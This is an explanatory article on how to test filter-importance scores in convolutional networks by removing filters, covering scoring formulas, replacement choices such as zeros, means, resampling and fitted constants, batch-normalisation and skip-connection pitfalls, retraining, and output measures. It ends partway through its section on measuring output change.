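# Testing filter-importance scores by removing filters from a convolutional network

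## What a filter-importance score claims and how removal tests it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that passes an image through a series of layers and outputs a number for each class the image might belong to. Its main working parts are filters, small grids of numbers learned in training. Filters respond to visual patterns, such as edges or blotches of colour in the early layers and wheels in the later ones. A network can have thousands of filters. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) count 4,224 in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that researchers still use for experiments.

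A filter-importance score is a single number that estimates how much one filter matters to the network's predictions. Engineers use these scores to decide which filters they can delete to make a network smaller and faster, and researchers use them to decide which filters to examine when explaining a prediction. Many formulas exist, they often give conflicting results, and nobody has a list of the filters that really matter to check them against. The usual test is therefore removal, or ablation, which means overriding a filter in the trained network so that it no longer carries information about the image, running the same images again, and measuring how much the output changes. A score is faithful if it reflects what the filter does in the network's computation, so a faithful score should identify the filters whose removal changes the output.

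### From an image to class probabilities

*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, part of the notes for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, describes a very small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. The first layer might have 12 filters. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours has 75 weights and one extra number, the bias. It slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds the bias. The results form a grid called the filter's activation map, so 12 filters produce 12 maps.

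A step called ReLU then sets every negative value to zero, and a pooling step shrinks each map to 16 by 16. The last layer computes a weighted sum of all the remaining numbers for each of the ten classes, and these ten raw outputs are called logits. Practical networks stack several convolutional layers before the last layer. In Oakland University's *CNN Architecture Explorer*, a teaching demo, three successive layers have 32, 64 and 128 filters, and each filter in the second layer reads all 32 maps of the first. An early filter's output passes through every later step before it affects a logit, which is the main reason the filter's importance is hard to determine directly.

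Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives probabilities of about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for ship when their logits are 4, 2 and 1. If removing one filter lowers the cat logit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the cat probability falls by 42 percentage points to 42%. The dog probability rises from 11% to 42%, although its logit has not changed, because each softmax probability depends on the logits of all the classes.

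### The common scores

In the formulas below, $a_m$ is the value of a filter's activation map at position $m$, $M$ is the number of positions, and $F$ is the output under study, usually one class's logit or probability.

The simplest score ignores the image altogether. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) adds up the absolute values of the filter's weights, its L1 norm:

$$\text{weight norm} = \sum_i \lvert w_i \rvert$$

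The reasoning is that filters with small weights tend to produce weaker activation maps than others in the same layer. Ranking filters by norm is useful only if the norms differ enough. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) examined the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another standard classifier, and found most norms between 0.8 and 1.0. Even the lowest-ranked filter there has a norm of about 0.8, and the paper argues that such filters still contribute significantly.

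Mean activation looks at the map itself, on the assumption that a detector which barely fires is of little use to the task:

$$\text{mean activation} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m a_m$$

Neither formula includes anything downstream of the filter. A filter can fire strongly and still have little effect on later layers, and Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) found evidence that this happens in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They studied the 4,096 neurons of a fully connected layer in VGG-16, rather than filters, and tested whether the network could still recognise a class when they kept only the top-ranked neurons. The reduced network matched the original with as few as 1% of the neurons when they were ranked by an influence measure, but it needed at least half when they were ranked by average activation.

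Gradient times activation brings in the later layers. The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_m$ says how fast the output changes as the value at position $m$ changes:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{activation} = \sum_m a_m \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_m}$$

This score estimates how much removing the filter would lower $F$. If $F$ were a linear function of the map, setting the map to zero would lower $F$ by exactly this amount. Molchanov and colleagues derived their version, the Taylor score, in the same way. They started with the change in the training loss when a map is set to zero, kept only the first term of its Taylor expansion, and took the absolute value of the average over positions.

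Networks are not linear, however, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives toy cases where the forecast fails. In one, an example of saturation, a unit's value is twice the input and the next step caps it at 1 (the printed formula has a maximum where the argument needs a minimum). With an input of 1, the unit's value is 2 and the output is 1. The gradient is zero because a small change has no effect above the cap, so the score is also zero, yet setting the unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The reverse error, overshoot, occurs when a threshold follows the unit. If the next step subtracts 1 and sets negative values to zero, a unit at 1.1 has a score of 1.1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.1.

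Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over a chosen set of inputs $P$ and leaves out the activation:

$$\text{internal influence} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right]$$

The set can be a single image, all images of one class, or a series of images that fade in from black. Averaging over a fade helps with saturation, since some of the faded images lie below the cap. But the formula can give the wrong sign. In another toy case from Dhamdhere and colleagues, a unit takes the value −1 and the output copies it. The gradient is +1, so internal influence is +1, even though setting the unit to zero would raise the output by 1.

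Conductance, their own proposal, repairs this by multiplying the gradient by the rate at which the filter's values change as the image fades in from a baseline such as a black picture ($\alpha$ runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the full image):

$$\text{conductance} = \int_0^1 \sum_m \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_m}\,\frac{d a_m}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Conductance measures the part of the output's rise that flows through the filter, and the conductances in one layer add up to the difference between the outputs on the image and on the baseline, a black image. It is 1 in the saturation case and −1 in the sign case, and both values agree with removal. In general the agreement need not be exact, because conductance measures change from the black image, whereas removal measures change from whatever value replaces the filter's map.

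### Fixing the claim before the test

Two people can call the same filter "important" and expect different effects from removing it. Leino and colleagues make the term more precise by specifying which inputs and which output the score is about.

A filter-importance score can be local, describing a filter's effect on one image, or global, describing its average effect over many. For example, a filter that detects beds may determine the prediction for one bedroom photograph but have no effect on a thousand street scenes. The filter can correctly have a high local score for that photograph and a low global score. Testing the local score against the filter's average effect over the dataset would therefore wrongly reject it.

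Sign also matters when scores are averaged. A negative signed score predicts that removing the filter will raise the output, while an unsigned score predicts only the size of the change. Mean activation after ReLU cannot be negative, so it cannot identify a filter that lowers the class's output. Molchanov and colleagues point out that in a fully trained network the gradient of the loss averages to about zero, and so does every filter's signed score, but the average of the absolute values still differs between filters. They therefore treat signed and absolute change in the loss as separate definitions of importance, and found that pruning by the absolute change preserved accuracy better.

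Mixing signed and absolute values invalidates a test. Suppose that removing three filters, one at a time, changes the class probability by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and that a signed score predicts all three changes perfectly. The correlation between that score and the absolute size of the changes (0.3, 0 and 0.3) is exactly zero.

The choice of output matters at least as much. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single filters from AlexNet, an early classifier, which they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. These filters are unimportant to overall accuracy,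 though they matter for particular classes.

The same experiments also tested class selectivity, a measure of how far a filter prefers one class to the others, which earlier researchers had reported was a poor guide to a filter's importance. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but found that selectivity is a good guide to the damage in the class that suffers most. Both results used the same score and the same method of removal. They differ because a large loss in one class out of 365 almost vanishes in the average. AlexNet is an old and small network, so the percentages may not carry over to later ones, but this effect of averaging doesn't depend on the network.

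A score for one class can measure a filter's influence on that class alone or relative to another class. Leino and colleagues compare a score for *sports car* with a score for *sports car* rather than *convertible*, which they compute from the difference between the two outputs. For the comparative score, the most influential filter in one of VGG-16's middle layers picked out the car's hard top. Removing that filter should shrink the gap between the two classes, but it might barely change the probability of *sports car* relative to all the unrelated classes. Testing a score for the whole output requires a measure that is sensitive to any shift among the classes, such as the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after removal.

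A score can also measure a filter's effect alone or its contribution to a group. Removing only that filter gives its leave-one-out effect. If two filters detect the same thing, each may have a leave-one-out effect near zero because the other compensates, but removing both does great harm. High scores for both filters would therefore reflect their joint effect but not their individual ones. The Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, addresses this by averaging a filter's effect over many possible groups. Zhou and colleagues also removed filters in groups, adding at each step the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters reduced accuracy on the class by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random groups had almost no effect. Testing every possible group is infeasible for a network with 4,224 filters.

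"Importance" is also often used for a different claim, that a network can learn to do without its low-scoring filters. In pruning, engineers usually retrain the network after deleting filters, and the remaining filters can take over the work of the deleted ones. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared two pruning scores of the deleted parameters with accuracy after retraining. The correlation was −0.006 for weight magnitude and 0.046 for the Taylor score, neither distinguishable from zero. These results are evidence against using either score to judge what a network can learn to do without. They provide little evidence about which filters the network was using before retraining, which is all that a removal test without retraining measures.

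### The two forms of the test

A removal test takes one of two forms. The simpler form removes some high-scoring filters, separately removes the same number of low-scoring ones, and checks whether removing the high-scoring group does more damage. The more demanding form covers all filters, or a broad sample of them, and checks whether damage rises with score across the whole range. Dhamdhere and colleagues state the premise of this second form, that removing a unit should have an effect roughly commensurate with its score.

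*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes both forms for the passages of text that a language model uses to write an answer, rather than for filters. The first measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls when the *k* highest-scoring passages are removed. The second adds up the scores in arbitrary sets of passages and treats each sum as a prediction of the effect of removing that set. Adding the scores assumes that there are no duplicates of the kind described above.

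*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) is a recent example of the group form. It scored whole layers of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model. Dropping the top-ranked layer's contribution cut accuracy on a 100-class image set from 80.54% to 74.94%. Dropping all the low-ranked layers and keeping only the top four left accuracy within 0.2% of normal. Both results are needed to test the ranking. If dropping the low-ranked layers had also lowered accuracy by five or six points, the fall for the top layer would have shown that layers matter, but not whether the ranking was right.

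For filters, the comparison should also include random groups of the same size. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) did this on VGG16 and ResNet50, using a heatmap score that depends on the network's output. The score stayed at about 99.5% of its original value when the researchers removed random sets of channels. It fell heavily for most methods when they removed sets of the same size picked for supporting the prediction, so the number of channels removed could not explain the drop.

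The second form requires a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points for score and damage lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient, or rank correlation, applies the same formula to the filters' ranks by score and by damage, so it reaches 1 whenever a higher score always goes with more damage, even if the relation is curved.

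A score can pass one form of the test and fail the other. It may identify the ten most important filters but rank the remaining thousands no better than chance. Such a score is good enough for explaining a single prediction but useless for choosing the least important half of the network to delete.

### A score without a removal test: frequency tagging

Some published scores rest on other evidence. Böge, Gunindi and colleagues (2026) rank filters with frequency tagging, a technique from neuroscience, in *A Biologically Inspired Filter Significance Assessment Method for Model Explanation*, a paper from the xAI 2025 conference. When a person watches a picture that flickers six times a second, recordings of their brain activity show a rhythm at that frequency and its multiples. If different parts of the picture flicker at different rates, researchers can tell which part a brain signal comes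 from.

To apply it to a network, the researchers turn one still image into 120 frames that span two seconds. The left half varies between half and full intensity at 6 Hz, the right half at 7.5 Hz. The network processes each frame, which gives a series of activations over time for every filter, and a Fourier transform splits the series into frequencies. With $A(f)$ for the strength of the filter's response at frequency $f$, the score is a signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over frequencies:

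$$\text{SNR}(f) = \frac{A(f)}{\text{mean of } A \text{ at neighbouring frequencies}}$$

The formula measures how cleanly a filter follows the flicker. Like mean activation, it doesn't take into account the layers after the filter, so a filter that tracks the flicker perfectly would score high even if the next layer multiplied its map by weights close to zero. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't depend on the strength of the response, so halving all of a filter's values would leave it unchanged.

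The idea comes from Böge, Gunindi and colleagues (2024), who tested it in *Adapting the Biological SSVEP Response to Artificial Neural Networks* on a small network, ResNet-32, with 100 images from CIFAR-10. They found clear peaks at the flicker frequencies, their multiples and combinations of the two, and values very close to zero elsewhere. They classed a filter as important if its ratio exceeded 150 on at least half of the images. Their inference that a filter that "responds distinctly to the flicker" is "crucial for the model" rests on an analogy with the brain. They did not remove any filters, and they call the experiment "by no means comprehensive".

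The later paper uses heatmaps to test the score. Class activation mapping methods, such as GradCAM, produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that favour a class by taking a weighted sum of activation maps. Böge and colleagues include only the maps from the 100 highest-scoring filters in this sum and compare the result with the ordinary heatmap on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main measure, energy concentration, is the share of the heatmap's total intensity in its hottest 20% of pixels. They also measure localisation, which is how often a box based on the heatmap overlaps sufficiently with the true box around the object. The results for GradCAM follow.

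| Network | Concentration, all filters | Concentration, top 100 | Localisation, all filters | Localisation, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 47.50% | 53.91% | 19.76% | 17.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.24% | 44.31% | 18.52% | 18.92% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 42.02% | 39.39% | 18.28% | 18.12% |

On VGG-16, the heatmaps became more concentrated but located the object less accurately. On ResNeXt-50, both concentration and localisation accuracy fell. Across all four heatmap methods and three networks, concentration rose in nine of twelve comparisons and top-1 localisation rose in six. The paper compares the chosen 100 filters with the full set but reports no run with 100 filters drawn at random, so even the gains in concentration might come from adding up fewer maps.

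A more basic difficulty is that leaving a filter out of the heatmap's sum does not remove it from the network. VGG-16 computes the same activations, logits and probabilities in both columns of the table, and only the heatmap differs. Concentration and localisation therefore cannot show whether the network's predictions depend on the 100 chosen filters. Both measures would have been the same even if later layers did not use some of those filters at all. Testing for dependence would require overriding the same 100 filters inside VGG-16 and checking how its predictions change.

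## How to remove a filter from a trained network

The next layer of a network has weights for every map it reads, so whoever runs the test must choose what to send it in place of a removed filter's map. Even deleting the filter and the next layer's weights for it has the same effect as sending a map of zeros.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, consider a filter fully removed only if its replacement does not depend on the input. A tester could replace a bed detector's map with a constant or with the map from a randomly chosen photograph, but not with a fainter copy of the original map. They distinguish two kinds of damage from a replacement. Deletion is the loss of the information that the filter carried about the image. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement itself, either because the network processes the image as if it were a different one, or because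 later layers receive a combination of values that never arose in training. A removal test should measure deletion, and the methods below differ mainly in how much spoofing they add.

### Setting the weights to zero

The most direct method is to set all of the filter's weights to zero. The filter then outputs its bias at every position, or zero if it has no bias, though later layers may still receive a different value. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used this method on the 2,306 filters of a ResNet-18 and the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 to test whether summing scores across filters can predict the damage.

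ResNets and many other networks have a step called batch normalisation between the convolution and ReLU. It shifts and rescales the filter's output $y$ using four stored numbers: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that output during training, and a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.

$$\text{normalised output} = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

If the weights are zero and there is no bias, then $y = 0$ and the normalised output is $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$. For a filter with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\mu = -0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the "removed" filter outputs 1.3 at every position. If the filter's ordinary outputs follow a bell curve, their average after ReLU is only about 0.70, so zeroing the weights nearly doubles the average signal.

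With $\mu = +0.8$ the same edit would give −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. The sign of the stored mean therefore determines whether zeroing the weights silences a filter or amplifies it. The constant does not depend on the image, so the edit meets Li and Janson's condition. However, some of the measured damage may come from the 1.3 rather than from the loss of the filter. Shah and colleagues describe their method as zeroing only the convolution's weights in a ResNet, which would produce such constants.

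Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ must be zero, because setting only $\gamma$ to zero leaves $\beta$ and the filter still outputs 0.5. The network must also be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalisation computes the mean from the current batch of images, so an all-zero output has a mean of zero and the result is again $\beta$. A quick check is to run two different images after the removal and print the filter's map as the next layer receives it. The two maps should be identical and hold the intended value.

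### Setting the map to zero

If a filter's activation map is set to zero after batch normalisation and ReLU, batch normalisation cannot change the zeros before they reach the next layer. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed filters by fixing their activations, and stressed that they did not edit weights.

Dhamdhere and colleagues produced zeros differently in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, by setting the filter's bias to minus infinity. Adding minus infinity to any finite weighted sum gives minus infinity, which ReLU turns into zero at every position. This method changes only one number per filter. In networks with batch normalisation, that number should be $\beta$, which the network adds after the scaling, because a negative $\gamma$ would turn minus infinity into plus infinity.

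*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Zero is a better replacement value for filters followed by ReLU than for most components, because it is an ordinary output for them. The example filter above would output zero at about 31% of positions. However, a whole map of zeros can still be unusual. If a filter responds to a texture that appears somewhere in almost every photograph, a map of zeros signals to later layers that the texture is missing, and those layers may rarely have received that signal in training.

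### Replacing the map with its mean

To divide credit for a network's accuracy among its filters, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, removed each filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images. They reasoned that this stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the layer's average signal, whereas setting the output to zero would change that average.

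Zero and mean replacement also test different claims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. A head's output is a reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. The same is true of a filter. Suppose its map always lies between 5.0 and 5.2 for every image. Replacing the map with 5.1 changes no value by more than 0.1, so the damage will probably be slight. Setting it to zero removes a constant of about 5 that the next layer's weights depend on, so the prediction may collapse. Together, these results would show that the network needs the filter's output even though it carries almost no information about the image.

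Averaging a filter's output over both images and positions gives one number, and so a flat map. A separate mean for each position, averaged over images alone, preserves some layout, such as a sky detector's usual response near the top. The mean also depends on the reference images. If they are all bedrooms, the mean map of a bed detector still indicates a bed, and the test will understate the filter's importance for recognising bedrooms. Li and Janson had to correct a similar leak of information in text prompts. Their prompts differed in length, so the "mean" at the last position of the longest prompt was that prompt's own value.

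Morcos and colleagues removed more and more filters from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing each filter's output with either zeros or its mean at each position. The mean did significantly more damage, contrary to Ghorbani and Zou's reasoning. It may do more damage because real maps after ReLU contain many zeros and a few large values, so a moderate value at every position is less like the usual input to later layers than zeros are. The networks had only 11 layers and took tiny images, so the result may not hold for larger networks or images, but it shows that using the mean is not always less damaging when removing filters.

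### Replacing the map with one from another image

Resampling replaces the filter's map with the one the filter produces for a second, randomly chosen image. Later layers then receive a realistic map, with the usual zeros and peaks, but from the wrong image. The result depends on which image is chosen, so the tester should repeat the test with several images and average the results.

Resampling is especially prone to spoofing. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and distinguishes them using only one component. If the component's information disappeared, the best output would be 50% for each class, with a KL divergence of about 0.69. If the component's value comes from the other input, the network assigns all probability to the wrong class and the KL divergence is infinite. Resampling also changes a map more than replacing it with the mean does. The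 difference between two independent values has twice the variance of the difference between one value and the mean, so a resampled map typically lies about 1.4 times as far from the original as the mean does.

A more careful variant uses a second image that matches the first in everything except the feature under study, such as the same bedroom with the bed edited out. Language-model researchers call this counterfactual ablation and do it by swapping a few words. Matching the images reduces conflicts between the replaced map and the others. However, it removes the filter only partially, because the replacement still depends on the original image and carries everything the two images share.

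### Replacing the map with a fitted constant

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least harm. With $M(x)$ for the network's output on image $x$, and $M(x, a)$ for its output when the component has the value $a$, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output lies from the original one. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less average damage. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average over a mixture cannot be lower than the value for its best member. Any further damage under zeros, the mean or resampling must therefore come from spoofing, since the fitted constant contains no more information about the image than they do.

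Replacing a filter's output with its mean does not always give the smallest error. Suppose a filter outputs 0 on half of the images and 2 on the other half, and the next step subtracts 1 and sets negative values to zero, so the final output is 0 or 1. Replacing the filter's output with 0 makes the final output 0 on every image, with an average squared error of 0.5. Using the mean, 1, gives the same final outputs and error. Resampling picks the wrong value half of the time, so its error is also 0.5. A constant of 1.5 makes the final output 0.5 on every image and reduces the error to 0.25. The mean would be the best constant for squared error if everything after the filter were linear, as Li and Janson show, but setting negative values to zero is not a linear operation.

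No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the working parts of language models, uses a similar method with up to 1,000 steps per component, stopping early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps. Doing this for each of VGG-16's 4,224 filters would be far slower than setting them to zero, and the fitted constants would suit only the images and loss used to fit them.

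For the batch-normalised filter in the earlier example, the next layer would receive the following.

| Method | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| No removal | A varying map, average about 0.70 |
| Convolution weights set to zero | 1.3 everywhere |
| Scale γ set to zero | 0.5 everywhere |
| Map set to zero after ReLU, or β set to minus infinity | 0 everywhere |
| Overall mean | About 0.70 everywhere |
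| Map from another image | A varying map that describes the wrong image |
| Fitted constant | One value everywhere, which depends on the later layers |

### How far the methods disagree

In the most detailed comparison, Li and Janson removed each of 156 components (attention heads and the processing blocks between them) from the 2019 language model GPT-2. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary gives an apple to someone, where the right answer is the other person already named. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best older method when suitable pairs of inputs exist.

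| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Another input | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Fitted constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the fitted constant did only 11% of the damage that zeros did. This is not in itself evidence for the method, since the constants are fitted to minimise damage. The rank correlations are more informative, because the constants were not fitted to match the counterfactual results. They also matter directly for testing a score, because changing the replacement changes the order of the components, and so changes the correlation between score and damage.

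Zero and mean replacement differ most when a component's average output is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured the drop in accuracy on grammar tests after removing units from seven language models. In five models with average activations very close to zero, the drops under zero and mean replacement correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ significantly from zero. A filter's average after ReLU is positive unless the filter never fires, so convolutional networks probably resemble GPT-2 in this respect.

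Judging by results from transformers, the choice of replacement value matters less when removing a handful of filters than when removing most of a layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zeros, means and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points when they replaced a small set of important transformer components. When they replaced everything except that set, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

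### Networks with skip connections

Each block of a ResNet passes its input through two or three convolutions, each with batch normalisation. It then adds the original input to the result, channel by channel, and applies ReLU to the sum. Later layers therefore receive the maps from a block's last convolution only after the block's input has been added to them.

To remove one of these filters, the tester has to set its contribution to zero after its batch normalisation and before the addition. If the block's input at some position is 2.0 and the filter contributes −0.5, the sum is 1.5. Setting the contribution to zero gives 2.0, which is what later layers would receive if the filter had added nothing. Setting the sum to zero also erases the 2.0, which came from earlier filters. Setting $\beta$ to minus infinity erases it too, because the sum becomes minus infinity and ReLU then outputs zero.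 Setting only the weights to zero, with the batch-normalisation values used above, would raise the sum to 3.3.

Earlier filters in the block have their own ReLU and need no special treatment, but the filters that feed the addition are too important to leave out of the test. When Shah and colleagues searched ResNet-50 for filters they could zero to correct individual mistakes, over a quarter of the filters they chose were in the last convolutions of the final three blocks.

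Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied the same rule to whole blocks of recent vision models. They replaced the output of one processing step with its mean over 256 images and left the skip path untouched. They also compared each removal with an equally large but scrambled disturbance at the same place, to measure how much of the damage depends on what the block computed.

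### The off-distribution problem

Training fits the weights of later layers to maps that occur together in real images. Removing a filter breaks these combinations. If a bed detector's map is set to zero for a photograph of a bedroom, the detectors for pillows and headboards still respond, so later layers receive strong evidence of pillows and a headboard but none of a bed. They were not trained on such inputs. The class probability may fall because the network has lost evidence of the bed, or because the odd combination has unpredictable effects in later layers.

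Researchers first described this problem for pixels, where one remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content. That remedy largely fails inside a network because, as Li and Janson point out, a neuron's value is usually almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any change to one neuron therefore creates a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson reject the requirement that all internal values stay on-distribution, since an unfamiliar combination is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. Familiar combinations also do harm if they belong to a different image.

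In a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues point out that setting weights or activations to zero leaves the component in the computation and systematically shifts the activations off-distribution. Their scores predict the effect of that shift, and the researchers do not claim that the scores predict what a network without the filter would have done.

In Appendix E.2, Shah and colleagues checked whether the results depend on the ablation method. They took the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and halved the chosen filters' activations instead of setting them to zero. The outputs before and after this milder edit remained highly correlated even when it affected 30% of the filters. Scores fitted to halving predicted its effects with an average correlation above 0.75 for most group sizes between 1% and 40% of the filters. These scores were very similar to the ones fitted to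 zeroing, and they also predicted the effects of zeroing. The researchers conclude that both methods change the outputs similarly.

The experiment shows only that the scores hold up under a weaker version of the same edit, on one small network. Halving moves every value part of the way towards zero, so it should agree with zeroing wherever the network responds roughly in proportion to the change. A halved map also still contains all of the filter's information about the image, so it fails Li and Janson's condition for removal. The experiment did not test replacing the map with the mean, another image's map or a fitted constant, which move the activations in other directions.

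### Retraining after removal

If damage comes partly from unfamiliar values, retraining the network to adapt to them seems a natural solution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued for retraining when pixels are removed, using a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by a score, replace the top-ranked ones with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure accuracy. If the score is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

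Their strongest evidence comes from replacing pixels at random, without using an importance score. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Enough information therefore remained for a good classifier, and most of the fall came from the images' unfamiliar look.

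Hooker and colleagues showed how this can make a test misleading, using an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 input features carried information about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

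Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of retraining, which is that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the scores. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this inference can fail. They blurred the importance maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more faithful, yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a later variant with a different removal procedure.

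This seems to be because blurred maps remove solid patches, which are hard to reconstruct from their surroundings. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, whereas removing a single random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%, even though neither choice depended on the network.

The case for retraining is even weaker for filters than for pixels. When pixels are removed from every image, retraining cannot recover the information that only they contained. Removing a filter leaves the images intact, so the remaining filters can learn its function during retraining, as they do after pruning.

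Li and Janson consider training with dropout from the start. Dropout sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn that a zero may mean missing information. Zeroing a filter then measures the effect of deleting it more accurately, but in a different network, which dropout has pushed to spread its computation over many redundant units. Ghorbani and Zou also left the weights fixed, because even brief retraining for every set of filters they tried would take too much computation. Fixed weights are also right in principle for a score that describes a particular trained network, and the off-distribution problem has to be handled through the choice of replacement and suitable controls.

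### Matching the removal to the claim

Some scores imply a particular replacement value. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a filter's map to zero, so the fair test is to set the map to zero after the ReLU. A poor result from replacing the map with the mean would not count against the score. Conductance measures change from a black image, so the closest test is to replace the filter's map with the one it produces on a black image, which does not depend on the photograph.

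If a score is meant to show how much a filter's response to particular images matters, setting the filter's output to zero removes too much, because it also removes the constant part of the output. Replacing the output with its mean over reference images from all classes takes little computation, but a fitted constant is better if there is enough compute to fit it. When the question is why the network chose one class over a similar one, the closest test is to replace the output with the filter's output on a matched image that lacks the distinguishing feature.

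An engineer who plans to delete filters without retraining the network should test this by setting the filters' output maps to zero, which has the same effect as deletion. *Thinking Sparks!* similarly zeroes attention heads, as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when they are completely off. If the engineer plans to retrain after deleting the filters, the test should include retraining, and its result then applies to the retrained network.

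The frequency-tagging score of Böge and colleagues fits none of these cases, because its formula doesn't determine what should replace the filter's map. A test of such a score should use at least zeros and the mean as replacements, and report the score's correlation with damage for each. If the correlation is strong for one and weak for the other, anyone claiming that high-scoring filters are "crucial" should specify the kind of removal.

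## Which change in the output to measure

Running an image through a network before and after removing a filter produces two sets of logits and two sets of probabilities. Correlating the damage with an importance score requires reducing these to one number per filter, and there are several ways to do that. The choice can decide the outcome of the test. In an example below, one score has a rank correlation of 0.72, 0.30 or 0.00 with the damage from the same five removals, depending on how damage is measured.

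### Six measures

Below, $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and probability of class $k$ before the removal, $z'_k$ and $q_k$ are their values after it, and $c$ is the class the network originally predicted.

| Measure | Formula | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Logit drop | $z_c - z'_c$ | Any number |
| Margin drop | $m - m'$, where $m = z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k$ | Any number |
| Probability drop | $p_c - q_c$ | −1 to 1 |
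| Log-probability drop | $\ln p_c - \ln q_c$ | Any number |
| KL divergence | $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / q_k)$ | Zero or more |
| Accuracy loss | Share of images classified correctly before, minus the share after | −1 to 1 |

The logit drop is the simplest measure, but it can include changes that have no effect on the prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a filter that adds 5 to every logit has a logit drop of 5, even though removing it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The margin drop avoids this problem because subtracting the highest rival logit cancels any shift that the classes share.

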